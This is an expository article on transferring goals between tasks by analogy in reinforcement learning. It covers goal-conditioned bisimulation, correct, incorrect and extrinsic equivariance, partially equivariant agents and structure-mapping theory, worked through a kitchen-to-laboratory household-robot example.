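# Transferring goals between tasks when the analogy is not a symmetry: partial, many-to-one and groupoid correspondences

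## What does it take to give an agent a goal by analogy?

Goal transfer by analogy means telling an agent, such as a robot or a program, what to achieve in one setting by showing it what somebody achieved in another. The *source setting* is the one in the example, where the goal is plain. The *target setting* is the one where the agent has to act without being given a goal. To transfer the goal, the agent needs a *correspondence*, which is a rule that matches parts of one setting with parts of the other. The theory is simplest when the correspondence is a symmetry, such as turning a table through ninety degrees, because everything in one setting then has exactly one partner in the other, but most everyday analogies don't match things so exactly.

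A robot trained to reach goals usually receives each goal as a picture of the finished state. If the task is to dice a radish, someone must first dice that radish and photograph it, so the work is already done before the robot starts. In *Bisimulation Makes Analogies in Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Hansen-Estruch, Zhang and colleagues (2022) proposed giving the robot two pictures, one of a whole carrot and one of a diced carrot, and having it make the same change to the radish. In the poster for the paper, they argued that a change of state conveys a task better than any single state can. Their method, goal-conditioned bisimulation (GCB), can be written in one line of algebra, which makes its assumptions easy to see.

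### Tasks, rewards and policies

The standard model of a task is the Markov decision process (MDP). It has states, actions, the probability that an action in one state leads to each other state, a reward for every step, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. For example, a robot might have to put away a carton of milk. The state is where the robot and the carton are, the actions are moving, gripping and releasing, and the robot gets a reward of 1 when the carton is in the fridge. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, such as moving towards the fridge when the robot is holding the carton.

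In the goal-conditioned version, the reward is 1 for a step that lands in the goal state g and 0 for any other step. A single policy takes both the current state s and the goal g as inputs, so it can serve many goals. Hansen-Estruch and colleagues call the pair (s, g) a task and ask when two such pairs count as the same task.

### How goal-conditioned bisimulation finds a new goal

Bisimulation is an older idea for simplifying an MDP. It groups two states together if every action earns the same reward in both and leads with the same probabilities to the same groups. GCB applies the idea to state-goal pairs and softens it into a distance. For two tasks, and a policy π that works on both,

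d(s₁, g₁; s₂, g₂) = |r₁ − r₂| + γ · W,

where r₁ and r₂ are the rewards π earns at the next step and W measures how far apart the two tasks are after that step. (W is a Wasserstein distance, the least average distance over which one must move probability to turn one distribution of outcomes into the other.) A guarantee comes with it: the total discounted reward that π can expect on the two tasks differs by no more than d.

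A neural network φ, the pair encoder, turns each pair (s, g) into a list of 256 numbers, and training pushes the distance between two such lists towards d. On its own φ is no help in the target setting, because it needs the goal as an input and the goal is exactly what is missing. So GCB trains a second network ψ, the state encoder, which takes one state at a time, and ties the two together by the condition

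ψ(g) − ψ(s) = φ(s, g).

The code for a task is the difference between the code of its end and the code of its start. Given an example (s₁, g₁) and a new state s₂, the new goal g₂ should then sit at

ψ(g₂) = ψ(s₂) + φ(s₁, g₁).

Suppose, for simplicity, that ψ records only a drawer's place along a wall and how far open it is. An open drawer at place 2 has the code (2, 1), and once closed it has (2, 0), so the example's difference is (0, −1). Adding that to (7, 1), the code for an open drawer at place 7, gives (7, 0), the code for a closed drawer at place 7. The drawer's colour doesn't affect the result because ψ doesn't record it. *Dual Goal Representations* (2025) states the general standard that such codes should keep enough information to act optimally and discard whatever has no bearing on reaching the goal.

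Setting s equal to g in the condition gives φ(g, g) = 0, because a finished task involves no change. A trained network does not automatically satisfy this equation, so Hansen-Estruch and colleagues subtract φ(g, g) from φ(s, g) before fitting ψ. Performance fell markedly without this correction.

### The drawer-and-button test

The 2022 experiment ran in simulation, with a robot arm facing two stacked drawers and a button. The arm had to either move the top drawer to a set position or press the button, which opens or closes the bottom drawer. Training used 50,000 recorded steps from a noisy scripted controller that reached its goal in about 80% of attempts. For each trial, the researchers built an analogous example by shifting and turning the drawers, usually also changing the colours and the clutter on the table. The policy received the code of the current state, ψ(s₂), and the difference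 between the example's state and goal, φ(s₁, g₁), but never an image of the goal it had to reach.

GCB succeeded in 40% of trials. The best competing representation, a variational autoencoder (a network that learns to compress images and rebuild them), succeeded in 28%. With unrelated video playing in the background, GCB's success rate fell to 30%, and the best competitor was then contrastive predictive coding, at just under 15%.

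The researchers also ran the ordinary test in the same environment, without the video, giving the policy a true image of the goal. GCB succeeded 44% of the time and the autoencoder 52%. Replacing the goal image with an example from elsewhere thus lowered GCB's success rate by about 4 percentage points and the autoencoder's by about 24, which is better evidence for the method than the headline figure. But this evidence covers only close analogies. The example always came from the same furniture, moved and repainted, so every drawer and the button had a direct counterpart. The researchers did not test the carrot and the radish.

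GCB's formula for d can also count unrelated tasks as the same. In a deterministic environment, it puts two tasks at distance zero whenever the policy finishes both in the same number of steps, because the rewards then agree at every step. The trained encoder separated tasks more finely than this, with nearest neighbours among the encoded pairs tending to share the kind of task and the position of the arm relative to its object. But Hansen-Estruch and colleagues list the dependence on step counts as a limitation. More generally, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, found that conventional bisimulation distances cannot represent certain distinctions between states, and attributed this to an imprecise definition of the reward gap.

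*Learning Transferable Skills using Goal-Conditioned Bisimulation* (Abbasfar, Azimmohseni and Rohban, October 2026), a successor, compares tasks by actions instead of rewards, counting two tasks as close when the recorded actions that accomplish them are close. The researchers trained a simulated four-legged robot on one maze and tested its skills in mazes with other layouts, where it succeeded 84% of the time. When they put the 2022 representation, GCB, into the same system, success dropped to zero. They explain that agreement in reward does not make the same sequence of actions correspond to the same direction in the code. Because the maze experiment used GCB inside a different method, it does not overturn the drawer results, but it suggests that matching rewards is a weak basis for saying that two changes are alike.

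### Adding a vector is a group action

Here, a group is a collection of transformations that includes doing nothing, the inverse of each member, and the result of doing any two members in succession. For example, the rotations of a square tray by 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees form a group. A group action applies each member of a group to a set of things, so that the do-nothing member moves nothing and applying two members in succession has the same effect as applying their combination. The tray's rotations act on the possible positions of a cup on the tray.

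A function is invariant under the action if its output stays the same when the input is transformed, as the number of cups does when the tray turns. It is equivariant if its output changes in the matching way. The direction in which a robot must reach for a cup is equivariant because it turns with the tray.

For goals, this has a precise payoff. Tangri, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Equivariant Goal Conditioned Contrastive Reinforcement Learning*, consider MDPs in which the transition probabilities and rewards stay the same when one applies a group member h to the state, the action and the goal together. They prove that the best policy then satisfies

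π(hs, hg) = h π(s, g).

When a task is symmetric under rotation, rotating its solution gives a solution to the rotated task. *Equivariant Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2024) states more carefully, for MDPs without a separate goal, that at least one optimal policy is equivariant. Other optimal policies may not be, because when two routes are equally good, a policy may choose between them differently after the task is rotated. *SO(2)-Equivariant Reinforcement Learning* (2022), where SO(2) is the group of rotations in a plane, describes the need for invariant rewards and dynamics as a key limitation, and notes that a camera not looking straight down is enough to break the assumption. An agent that relies on a symmetry its environment lacks can end up pursuing the wrong goal.

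GCB names no rotations, but it has a group all the same. Vectors form a group under addition: zero changes nothing, −v undoes v, and v followed by w is v + w. They act on the codes of states by sending x to x + v. Write t for the difference between the two starting points, ψ(s₂) − ψ(s₁). The formula for the new goal then rearranges to

ψ(g₂) = ψ(g₁) + t.

So the vector t that takes the source's start to the target's start also takes the source's goal to the target's goal. The map from one setting to the other is a translation, which shifts everything by the same amount, and using it requires four assumptions.

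A translation can be applied to the code of any state. Adding the carrot-dicing vector to the code of a kitchen that contains only a glass of water gives another list of 256 numbers, whether or not any state has that code. To display their inferred goals, Hansen-Estruch and colleagues looked up the nearest state in a test set, a method that returns a state even when none has the inferred code.

The algebra also implies that every task has a reverse. If v represents dicing a carrot, −v should represent putting it back together. This conflicts with the distance d. Tasks that no policy can accomplish never earn a reward, so d puts them all at distance zero from one another and φ must give them the same code. By the condition on ψ, their reverses must share a code too. If both requirements held exactly, and any state could be a goal, dicing a carrot and burning a letter would be the same task,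 since neither can be reversed. The contradiction remains even though training on a limited set of recorded goals need not reveal it.

Translations can be combined in any order with the same result, but for many real changes the order matters. Someone who turns left and then steps forward ends up in a different place from someone who steps forward and then turns left. Rotations and steps still form a group, so the problem here is specific to treating changes as addition.

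Finally, a translation never sends two different points to the same point. Closing a half-open drawer and closing a fully open one both end with the same closed drawer. If "close the drawer" were one vector, the two starting states would need identical codes, and the agent could not tell them apart. If the codes differ, closing the drawer from each state has to count as a separate task.

Wei, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Additively Compositional Latent Actions for Embodied AI*, measured how closely learned differences add up. They worked with latent actions, vectors that a network infers from two video frames to represent the movement between them. They prove that if the vector from frame i to frame k always equals the vector from i to j plus the vector from j to k, then the vector from a frame to itself is zero, reversing a movement flips the sign, and any closed loop sums to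 zero. For three earlier models trained without this constraint, the squared mismatch on one robot dataset was 37% to 96% of the average squared size of a latent action. A training term that rewards additivity reduced it to 9%. But on a benchmark outside the training data, the new model's vector for "nothing happened" was larger than its vector for an average movement. Wei and colleagues treat additivity as an approximation that is good within a single scene and over two or three seconds, and they filtered out robot clips with large rotations.

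Within those limits, giving a goal by analogy works well enough that people keep using it. *DexLatentWorld* (November 2026) presents a predictive model for robot manipulation. When latent actions inferred from one recorded movement were applied to the opening frame of another, the model predicted a corresponding motion in the new scene. The evidence is a set of plotted trajectories for short movements.

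### The kitchen and the laboratory

The difference between start and end can be a set of changed object properties instead of a vector. *Adaptation of Task Goal States from Prior Knowledge* (2025) represents a goal by which properties of which objects changed during a single demonstration, then plans actions that bring about those changes in a new environment. *ASPECT* (2026) uses a language model to list how the target task differs from the source task, map the differences back to the source, and rewrite the description of the scene where needed. The correspondence may also be incomplete at first. *Analogy making as amortised model construction* (2025) gives the example of a child who understands doors and keys and is learning about email and passwords. A parent supplies some of the matches, and the child has to work out the rest.

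A small example has all of these difficulties but no neural networks. A household robot has a value for putting an item away in each of four places in a kitchen. Somebody moves it to a laboratory and tells it to tidy up there as it did at home. The laboratory has five places: a cold store, an open shelf, a locked solvent cabinet, a waste bin and a hazardous-waste drum. The robot has no values for these places, but it has a map f from the target to the source, that is, from laboratory places to kitchen places.

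| Kitchen place | Value of putting an item there | Laboratory places that f sends there |
|---|---|---|
| Fridge | 1 | Cold store |
| Cupboard | 0.4 | Open shelf, locked solvent cabinet |
| Fruit bowl | 0.1 | None |
| Bin | 0 | Waste bin |

The hazardous-waste drum is missing from the table because it lies outside the *domain* of f, the set of situations for which f has a value. f sends both the shelf and the cabinet to the cupboard, although one is open and the other locked, and it sends nothing to the fruit bowl. No translation or other member of a group action does this. The natural first move is to give each situation in the domain the value of the kitchen situation that f sends it to, a construction called the pullback. Whether this gives the robot the right goal depends on what its owner would want done with the cabinet and the drum, neither of which is in the kitchen.

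## How do analogies fail to be symmetries, and what does it cost to pretend otherwise?

An everyday analogy can fail to be a symmetry by breaking any of the requirements of a group action, or by not preserving rewards and dynamics. The table gives an example of each failure.

| Failure | Example | Requirement it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Undefined in places | The hazardous-waste drum has no counterpart in the kitchen | A transformation applies to every situation |
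| Many-to-one | f sends the open shelf and the locked cabinet to the cupboard | Every transformation has an inverse |
| One-to-many | From kitchen to laboratory, the cupboard matches both the shelf and the cabinet | A transformation gives exactly one result |
| Available only between some pairs of settings | The robot has one map from laboratory to kitchen and another from garage to shed, and neither can follow the other | Any two transformations combine |
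| Only approximately true | The cold store is like the fridge, but cold enough to freeze lettuce | Rewards and dynamics stay the same |

The many-to-one and one-to-many examples are the same matches read in opposite directions, but they cause different problems. Going from laboratory to kitchen, the robot gets equal values for the shelf and the cabinet when perhaps they should differ. Going from kitchen to laboratory, "put it in the cupboard" could mean either the shelf or the cabinet. The laboratory and garage maps are a case for groupoids, in which two arrows combine only if one ends where the other begins.

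When an analogy is only approximately true, the transformation may still be a group action. In a gridworld, a simulated room of square cells that an agent crosses one step at a time, a quarter turn sends every cell to a cell, and four quarter turns restore the room. A steady wind from the west doesn't change this, but it makes walking east easier than walking north, so turning a good route no longer gives a good route.

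### Correct, incorrect and extrinsic equivariance

If a designer builds the symmetry into the agent even though it doesn't hold, the harm depends on what the transformation maps a situation to. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Equivariant Models in Domains with Latent Symmetry* (Wang, Park and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes three cases. *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) later defines them point by point, so one model can fall under different cases in different situations.

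Write u(x) for the true answer in situation x, p(x) for the probability that x arises, and h for a member of the group. For a situation x that does arise, the equivariance of the model is

- correct at x under h if hx also arises and u(hx) = h u(x);
- incorrect if hx arises but u(hx) ≠ h u(x);
- extrinsic if hx never arises, so that p(hx) = 0.

Turning pictures of digits upside down gives examples of correct, incorrect and extrinsic equivariance. A 0 is still a 0, so the equivariance is correct. A 6 becomes a 9, so the equivariance is incorrect. An upside-down 4 is not a digit and never appears in the data, so the equivariance is extrinsic.

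### The least error an invariant model can make

Incorrect equivariance puts a floor under the error, which Wang and colleagues derived in 2023. Take an invariant model, which must give the same answer for x and for hx whatever h is. The orbit of x is the set of all situations that the group can carry x to, so the model has a single answer c for the whole orbit O. Its squared error there, weighted by probability, is

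Σ p(z) (u(z) − c)², with z running over O.

Setting the derivative with respect to c to zero gives Σ p(z) (u(z) − c) = 0. The best c is therefore the average of the true answers in the orbit, weighted by how often each situation arises. With that c, the sum equals p(O) · Var(u on O), the probability of the orbit times the variance of the true answer within it. Adding up all the orbits gives

error ≥ Σ p(O) · Var(u on O).

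More training data cannot lower this floor. A model flexible enough to represent any invariant function can reach it but not go below it.

Treating an analogy as a symmetry can give a robot a badly wrong goal in a rare situation while the average error stays small. Suppose a kitchen has a fridge on the left and an oven of the same size on the right, and a designer tells the robot that mirror images are equivalent. Putting milk in the fridge is worth 1 and putting it in the oven is worth 0, but the robot must now give both the same value. If it deals with the fridge 90% of the time and the oven 10% of the time, the best single value is 0.9, and the mean squared error is 0.9 × 0.1² + 0.1 × 0.9² = 0.009 + 0.081 = 0.09. Nine tenths of that error comes from the oven, where the robot values putting the milk at 0.9 instead of 0.

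The derivation uses the group only to establish that the model must give one answer for a whole set of situations. It therefore applies equally to the fibres of f, the sets of laboratory places that f sends to the same kitchen place. Suppose the owner would value the shelf at 0.4 and the cabinet at 0, and the robot uses them equally often. The best single value for both is their average, 0.2, which has a mean squared error of 0.04. The pullback copies 0.4 from the cupboard to both, which raises the error to 0.08.

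The same argument applies to equivariant models, whose answers transform with the input, if we first transform each true answer back to a common orientation and then take the variance. This requires that the transformation not change an answer's length. When the answers are labels, the lowest possible error rate is the total probability of situations whose label differs from the most common label in their orbit.

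Wang and colleagues tested the accuracy limit for classification on printed digits, using a network invariant to quarter turns and reflections. Such a network cannot distinguish a 6 from a 9, which should limit its accuracy to 50% on those two digits and 90% overall. It scored 63% on 6, 76% on 9 and 92.5% overall, compared with 96.6% for an unconstrained network. The researchers suspect that it exceeded the limit because a rotated 9 is not quite a 6 in some fonts.

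Results from a simulated robot arm were closer to the theory. The arm either stacked blocks, which works equally well when mirrored, or sorted them, with the red cube going left and the yellow triangle right. A mirror-equivariant policy cannot distinguish left from right, so if a fraction c of the tasks are stacking, its success rate can be at most 0.5 + 0.5c. The measured success rate closely followed this bound.

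### When the symmetry leads outside the data

Extrinsic equivariance sets no such floor, because an answer for a situation that never arises does no harm. It can even help. In the 2022 experiments, Wang and colleagues trained simulated robots on five manipulation tasks with a tilted camera. Rotating a picture from a tilted camera isn't the same as rotating the objects in it, and it produces a picture the camera would never take. Policies with picture rotations built in still learned better than every unconstrained alternative. Their performance fell as the researchers lowered the camera from directly overhead, most sharply between 30 and 15 degrees.

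The 2023 paper gives a counterexample with four points in three-dimensional space and a model that can only separate them with a flat boundary. The third coordinate alone distinguishes the two classes. But if the model must be invariant when that coordinate changes sign, it can no longer use it. This equivariance is entirely extrinsic, because none of the mirrored points is in the data. In the other two coordinates, each class occupies two opposite corners of a square, so no straight line classifies more than three of the four points correctly.

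The same thing happened in a robot sorting task. Wang and colleagues coloured the left and right halves of the workspace different shades of grey, so that a mirrored picture never matched a real one. The mirror-equivariant policy, which had to infer left and right from the shades, succeeded 71.5% of the time, compared with 99.5% for an unconstrained policy that could distinguish them directly.

So it seems to matter whether the agent needed the information that the symmetry removes. Lawrence, Hofgard and colleagues (2025), in *To Augment or Not to Augment?*, found evidence for this on a larger scale. They trained a classifier to tell original examples from randomly rotated ones. An accuracy of 50% means that all orientations are equally common, and one near 100% means that the examples nearly always appear in the same orientation. The classifier reached 94% on ModelNet40, a collection of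 three-dimensional object models, and 98% on QM9, a collection of small molecules, so both datasets are far from symmetric.

Training on randomly rotated copies nevertheless affected ModelNet40 and QM9 differently. It reduced accuracy on the original ModelNet40 test set from 78% to 62%, even though the symmetry holds for the labels (a rotated chair is still a chair). For nearly all the QM9 properties, it helped or did no significant harm. Lawrence and colleagues then measured how well orientation alone predicts the answer. For ModelNet40 it gave 12.5% accuracy, compared with 8.9% after random rotation, a ratio of 1.41. For the QM9 properties they tested, the corresponding ratios were between 1.02 and 1.05.

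### How one wall spoils values elsewhere

In image classification, an incorrect symmetry raises the lowest achievable error only on the orbits where it is incorrect. An agent that plans ahead is worse off, because the value of each state depends on the values of the states that can follow it, so an error in one state can spread to others. In *Partially Equivariant Reinforcement Learning in Symmetry-Breaking Environments*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2026) worked out how far these errors can spread.

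Let Q(s, a) be the total discounted reward that an agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts as well as possible afterwards. Learning algorithms estimate Q by repeating a one-step backup, which replaces the current estimate with

R(s, a) + γ · (the average, over possible next states s′, of the best Q(s′, a′)).

An agent that assumes a symmetry in effect does these backups in an averaged environment, where each state-action pair has the mean reward and transition probabilities of all its transformed copies. Suppose a gridworld has a wall in one place and open floor in the three places where quarter turns would put that wall, and the state records only where the agent and the goal are. In the averaged environment, an agent moving into any of these four places gets through three times in four and is blocked one time in four, whether or not the wall is there.

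Let ε_R be the difference in reward between the true and averaged environments for a given state and action, and ε_P the difference in their transition probabilities (half the sum of the absolute differences). A single backup is then wrong by at most

δ = ε_R + 2γ V_max ε_P,

where V_max is the largest possible reward divided by 1 − γ. To see how the error builds up, let D be the largest gap between the true values and the values in the averaged environment. One backup shrinks the existing gap by a factor γ and adds at most the largest δ, so D ≤ γD + max δ, and therefore

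D ≤ max δ / (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99, as in the gridworld experiments, the bound multiplies the worst local error by 100, and that error can affect states far from the wall. The bound explains how the error spreads but is much too loose to predict the size of its effect. If rewards are at most 1 in absolute value, then V_max is 100 and no two values can differ by more than 200. The bound exceeds 200 once ε_P reaches about 0.01, but ε_P is 0.75 at the wall in the example.

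Chang and colleagues repair this with a gate that switches the symmetry off where it fails. They train two networks to predict what happens after each action, one with the symmetry built in and one unconstrained. Where the symmetry holds, both can learn the true dynamics, so they agree. Beside the wall, the equivariant network can learn only the average, so they disagree. The method labels unusually large disagreements as violations, for instance those more than 1.5 standard deviations above the mean, and trains the gate λ(s, a) on these labels. The agent uses an equivariant estimate of Q where λ is 0 and an unconstrained one where λ is 1. The bound on the value gap becomes max (1 − λ)δ / (1 − γ), which is zero if the gate catches every violation. Because the bound depends on the worst case, missing one severe violation can leave it as high as before.

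The gridworld tests used a 15 × 15 grid with between 0 and 40 obstacles, 100,000 steps of experience and five random seeds. Without obstacles, the gate stayed near zero and the agent did as well as a fully equivariant one. As the researchers added obstacles, the fully equivariant agent deteriorated fastest, and the gated agent's lead over all the others grew. The gated agent also did best when 35% of moves went in an unintended direction. The fully equivariant agent recovered somewhat in this test, because random slips sometimes took it round an obstacle. The paper plots returns as curves without tabulating them, so the ranking of the methods is clearer than the margins between them.

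Results on simulated bodies were more mixed. With a million training steps and eight seeds, the gated method clearly won on a four-legged walker. On a one-legged hopper it learned fastest, but an ordinary agent ended slightly ahead. On a swimmer, whose symmetry is nearly exact, the fully equivariant agent finished ahead of the gated one. On a robot arm reaching for a given position and orientation, fully equivariant training became unstable or collapsed, and the gated method did best. The project page of Chang and colleagues shows the gate switching on near joint limits and near singularities, where an arm loses a direction of movement.

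The method needs extra computation and a rough guess at how common violations are, which is used to set the threshold. It also helps little when violations are everywhere. Under gravity, for example, it mostly falls back on the unconstrained networks.

### Other ways to keep part of a symmetry

*Learning Partial Equivariances from Data* (Romero and Lohit, 2022) applies a version of this idea to image recognition by letting each layer of a network learn which members of a group to be equivariant to. A photograph of an elephant may be slightly tilted but is rarely upside down, so a network might keep only rotations of up to 90 degrees either way. These rotations don't form a group, because two 60-degree rotations make a 120-degree rotation, so the equivariance is generally only approximate.

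In one test, Romero and Lohit rotated pictures of the digit 6 by random angles. The correct label was 6 if the rotation was within 90 degrees and 9 otherwise. A fully equivariant network scored 50%, no better than guessing, while a partially equivariant one scored 100%. On CIFAR-100, a standard set of photographs in 100 categories, the best partially equivariant version of their small network raised accuracy from 57.8% to 61.5%.

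Yu, Shi and colleagues bounded the performance that teams of agents lose by relying on an imperfect symmetry (*Leveraging Partial Symmetry for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*). McClellan, Brothers and colleagues (2025) sorted imperfect symmetries into four kinds (*PEnGUiN*). In the first, the error is small everywhere, as with a slightly biased sensor. In the second, only some transformations in the group are symmetries. For example, turning a drone about the vertical axis doesn't change how gravity affects it, but tipping it over does. In the third, the symmetry applies to only some parts of the input, and in the fourth, it fails only in one region.

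Their network mixes equivariant and unconstrained calculations in proportions α and 1 − α, and learns α from an agent's position and type. In a simulated chase with a penalty for entering the upper-right quarter of the field, the network learned a lower α in that quarter than elsewhere. It did better than both purely equivariant and purely unconstrained networks. Setting α by hand to 0 in the half of the field containing the penalty, and to 1 in the other half, made learning even faster. It therefore helps to tell the agent where an analogy fails if this is already known.

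Letting a network depart from a symmetry is also risky. *Positional Encoding is All You Need for Scalable Equivariance Constraint Relaxation* (November 2026) relaxes the constraint during training and restores it afterwards. The paper argues that a network free to break the symmetry can exploit peculiarities of its training data and become more vulnerable when conditions change. This matters a lot for goal transfer because the target setting is by definition a change of conditions.

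### What the repairs take for granted

Each of these methods starts with a known group and learns only where, or how strongly, that group holds. Chang and colleagues supply quarter turns for the gridworld and three-dimensional rotations for the robot arm, and specify how each rotation acts on every part of the state and on every action. Romero and Lohit start with a full group of rotations, sometimes with reflections, and learn which members to drop.

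We have no such starting point for the kitchen and the laboratory, because f doesn't belong to any group action. There are no transformed copies to average over and no equivariant predictor to compare with an unconstrained one.

The gated agent also relies on experience that the household robot doesn't have. Where its gate switches the symmetry off, the agent uses values learned from rewards it collected in the same environment. In goal transfer, the target setting supplies no rewards. The robot could learn that the solvent cabinet doesn't open like the kitchen cupboard by trying the doors, but that wouldn't tell it whether its owner wants the milk kept next to the solvents.

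## How does structure-mapping theory carry a goal across a partial match?

No group supplies the map from laboratory to kitchen, but psychologists have a theory of how people find such matches for themselves. Gentner (1983), in *Structure-Mapping*, proposed that people interpret an analogy by matching the relations in two settings and ignoring most of what the individual things are like. A battery is like a reservoir because both store energy and release it to power other things, even though they differ in size, shape and colour. Such a match is partial, since much of what people know about reservoirs has no counterpart in a battery.

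### Which facts an analogy carries

The theory first describes each setting as a set of statements about objects. An attribute describes one object, as in LOCKED(cabinet). A relation connects two or more objects, as in COLDER-THAN(fridge, worktop). A higher-order relation connects whole statements, as CAUSE connects "the fridge is colder than the worktop" to "milk lasts longer in the fridge than on the worktop".

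A correspondence between two descriptions should be one-to-one, so that no object has two partners. It should also have parallel connectivity, meaning that if two relations match, the things they relate must match too. If COLDER-THAN(fridge, worktop) matches COLDER-THAN(cold store, bench), the fridge must match the cold store and the worktop must match the bench. The correspondence mostly leaves out attributes. Among relations, people favour those that belong to a connected system, a preference Gentner calls systematicity.

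Rutherford's analogy compares the atom to the solar system, with the nucleus as the sun and the electron as a planet. People carry over the fact that the sun is more massive than the planet, but not the fact that it is hotter. Both facts have the same form, but only the difference in mass is connected to attraction, distance and orbit (if the planet were more massive, the sun would revolve around it).

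Gentner asked people to write down what comparisons such as "a cigarette is like a time bomb" meant. They wrote mostly about relations, and they gave the highest aptness ratings to the comparisons for which they had written the most relational information. Recalling a useful comparison is harder. *Analogy*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, describes early research in which people often failed to recall a helpful earlier case and tended to remember cases that were superficially similar, though other researchers later disputed these findings. When a person gives a robot an example, the robot does not have to recall one.

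### The structure-mapping engine

*The Structure-Mapping Engine* (Falkenhainer, Forbus and Gentner, 1989) describes a program that implements the theory. In its running example, water flows from a beaker to a vial through a pipe because the pressure in the beaker is greater. In the target, heat flows from hot coffee to an ice cube through a bar. The target description includes the temperature difference and the heat flow but does not connect them.

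The engine begins with local matches, pairing every source statement with every target statement that uses the same relation, so GREATER goes with GREATER and FLOW with FLOW. It then pairs their arguments, which matches the pressure in the beaker with the temperature of the coffee. Many of these pairings conflict. The beaker is also wider than the vial, so temperature could match diameter instead of pressure. Water could match heat, because both flow, or coffee, because both are liquids with a flat top.

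Next, the engine groups the matches into the largest clusters that are one-to-one and have parallel connectivity. Here it finds three clusters: one built on pressure and flow, one built on diameter, and one that pairs water with coffee.

For each cluster, the engine then searches for source statements that contain matched statements but have no partner themselves. It copies these into the target as candidate inferences, replacing each source object with its partner. The pressure cluster yields one candidate inference, that the temperature difference causes the heat to flow, and the other two clusters yield none.

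Finally, the engine scores the clusters. Each match gets a weight between 0 and 1 and passes 80% of it down to the matches between its arguments. For example, the match between the two flows has a weight of 0.79, so the match between pipe and bar gets 0.8 × 0.79 = 0.632. The match between beaker and coffee gets support from several relations and reaches 0.93. The weights in the pressure cluster add up to 5.99, against 3.94 for the diameter cluster and 2.44 for water and coffee. The engine therefore favours connected systems without using the meaning of CAUSE. The score measures how well two structures fit, and Falkenhainer and colleagues regard every candidate inference as a surmise that has to be tested by other means.

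### A goal as a candidate inference

The household robot can get a goal for the laboratory in the same way. Suppose it has these descriptions and has to put away an enzyme, among other things.

| Kitchen | Laboratory |
|---|---|
| The fridge is colder than the worktop | The cold store is colder than the bench |
| Milk lasts longer in the fridge than on the worktop | The enzyme lasts longer in the cold store than on the bench |
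| The difference in temperature causes the difference in how long milk lasts | The difference in temperature causes the difference in how long the enzyme lasts |
| Because milk lasts longer in the fridge, it belongs there | No counterpart |

The engine matches the fridge with the cold store, the worktop with the bench and the milk with the enzyme. The last kitchen statement contains a smaller statement that already has a match, so the engine copies the whole statement to the laboratory. This gives the laboratory a goal that nobody had stated for it: the enzyme belongs in the cold store because it lasts longer there.

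Structure mapping transfers the goal only because the kitchen description includes a reason for it. If the description had contained only the statement that milk belongs in the fridge, the engine would not have transferred it, even though milk and fridge both have counterparts. The engine likewise leaves out the beaker's greater width when it interprets heat flow in terms of pressure. The robot's original kitchen values, such as 1 for the fridge and 0.4 for the cupboard, are also statements without reasons. The pullback copies them without needing reasons, whereas structure mapping needs someone to write the reasons down.

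Suppose the kitchen description also includes the statement that unripe pears belong in the fruit bowl because the fridge is colder than the worktop. Part of this statement has a match, so the engine copies it, but nothing in the laboratory corresponds to the pears or the bowl, so the engine creates a placeholder for each. In science, a placeholder can be a useful guess about something not yet observed, but here it gives the robot a goal involving objects that may not exist. Conversely, if no kitchen statement matches anything about the hazardous-waste drum, the engine infers nothing about it.

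### Two places that resemble one cupboard

The map f sends both the open shelf and the locked solvent cabinet to the cupboard, which the one-to-one rule forbids. Suppose mugs belong in the kitchen cupboard because it is within reach of the worktop, and bleach belongs there because the door keeps a toddler away from it. In the laboratory, the shelf keeps beakers within reach of the bench, and the cabinet keeps solvents away from visitors.

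The engine builds two clusters. One pairs the cupboard with the shelf and supports the inference that beakers belong on the shelf. The other pairs the cupboard with the cabinet and supports the inference that solvents belong in the cabinet. Both can include the match between fridge and cold store. If the robot uses only the higher-scoring cluster, it has a goal for either the shelf or the cabinet, but not both, so the one-to-one rule has turned a many-to-one correspondence into a more partial one.

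Without the rule, the engine could make a worse mistake. If the cupboard could match both places at once, the engine might combine the bleach's match with the shelf's and infer that solvents belong on the open shelf. *The One-to-One Constraint in Analogical Mapping and Inference* (Krawczyk, Holyoak and Hummel, 2005) gives another example. In the source, Iraq invades Kuwait and is driven out, while in the target, Russia invades Afghanistan and Argentina invades the Falklands. A program without the rule could infer that Russia was driven out of the Falklands.

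Krawczyk and colleagues tested whether people draw such mixed inferences. They had 32 students read about imaginary creatures on one planet, each with a neighbour and a competitor that reacted in particular ways when it fed. The students then read about creatures on another planet, some of which shared one trait with each of two creatures from the first. When asked for counterparts, the students did report double matches, naming 1.90 counterparts on average for these ambiguous creatures, compared with 1.18 for creatures that had a single good match.

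The students then predicted how the neighbours and competitors on the new planet would react, and were told to write down every possibility. They produced 66% of the possible predictions that relied on one counterpart at a time, but only 1% of those that mixed two. People had also avoided mixed inferences in Markman's earlier experiments, but that may have been because those inferences sounded implausible. A separate group rated them 3.22 out of 10 for plausibility, against 6.72 for consistent ones. Krawczyk and colleagues removed this difference by rotating the materials, so that a statement that was mixed for one student was consistent for another.

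They conclude that people hold two separate one-to-one matches and reason from each in turn. A robot could do the same by keeping both clusters, taking its goal for beakers from one and its goal for solvents from the other. This works until the clusters give conflicting goals for the same object. For a bottle of solvent used every hour, one cluster gives the goal of keeping it within reach and the other gives the goal of locking it away. The scores can't resolve the conflict, because they measure structural fit and not how bad a mistake would be.

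Holyoak and Thagard's earlier program, ACME, favors one-to-one matches but doesn't require them. The meanings of the terms and the purpose of the analogy can outweigh this preference, so one object can be matched to two others. The 2005 experiment, which Holyoak co-authored, nevertheless found that people's inferences fit the strict one-to-one rule better. Forbus, Ferguson and colleagues (2017) likewise hold that one-to-one matching persists across a surprisingly broad range of mental processes, although Gentner had allowed in 1983 that some explanatory analogies are exceptions. These findings are about how people think, so a robot's designer might still prefer ACME's approach because it lets the purpose of the analogy directly influence the match.

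### When is the inference justified?

A well-structured analogy can lead to a false conclusion. If laboratory rules reserve the cold store for human blood samples, the enzyme doesn't belong there, even if the descriptions match well. In *A Logical Approach to Reasoning by Analogy*, Davies and Russell (1987) asked what a reasoner must know for the conclusion to follow with certainty.

The amount of similarity between two things is not enough to tell us which other properties they share. Make, model, year and condition settle a car's value but not its colour, so two cars that match on all four probably have the same value but may well be different colours.

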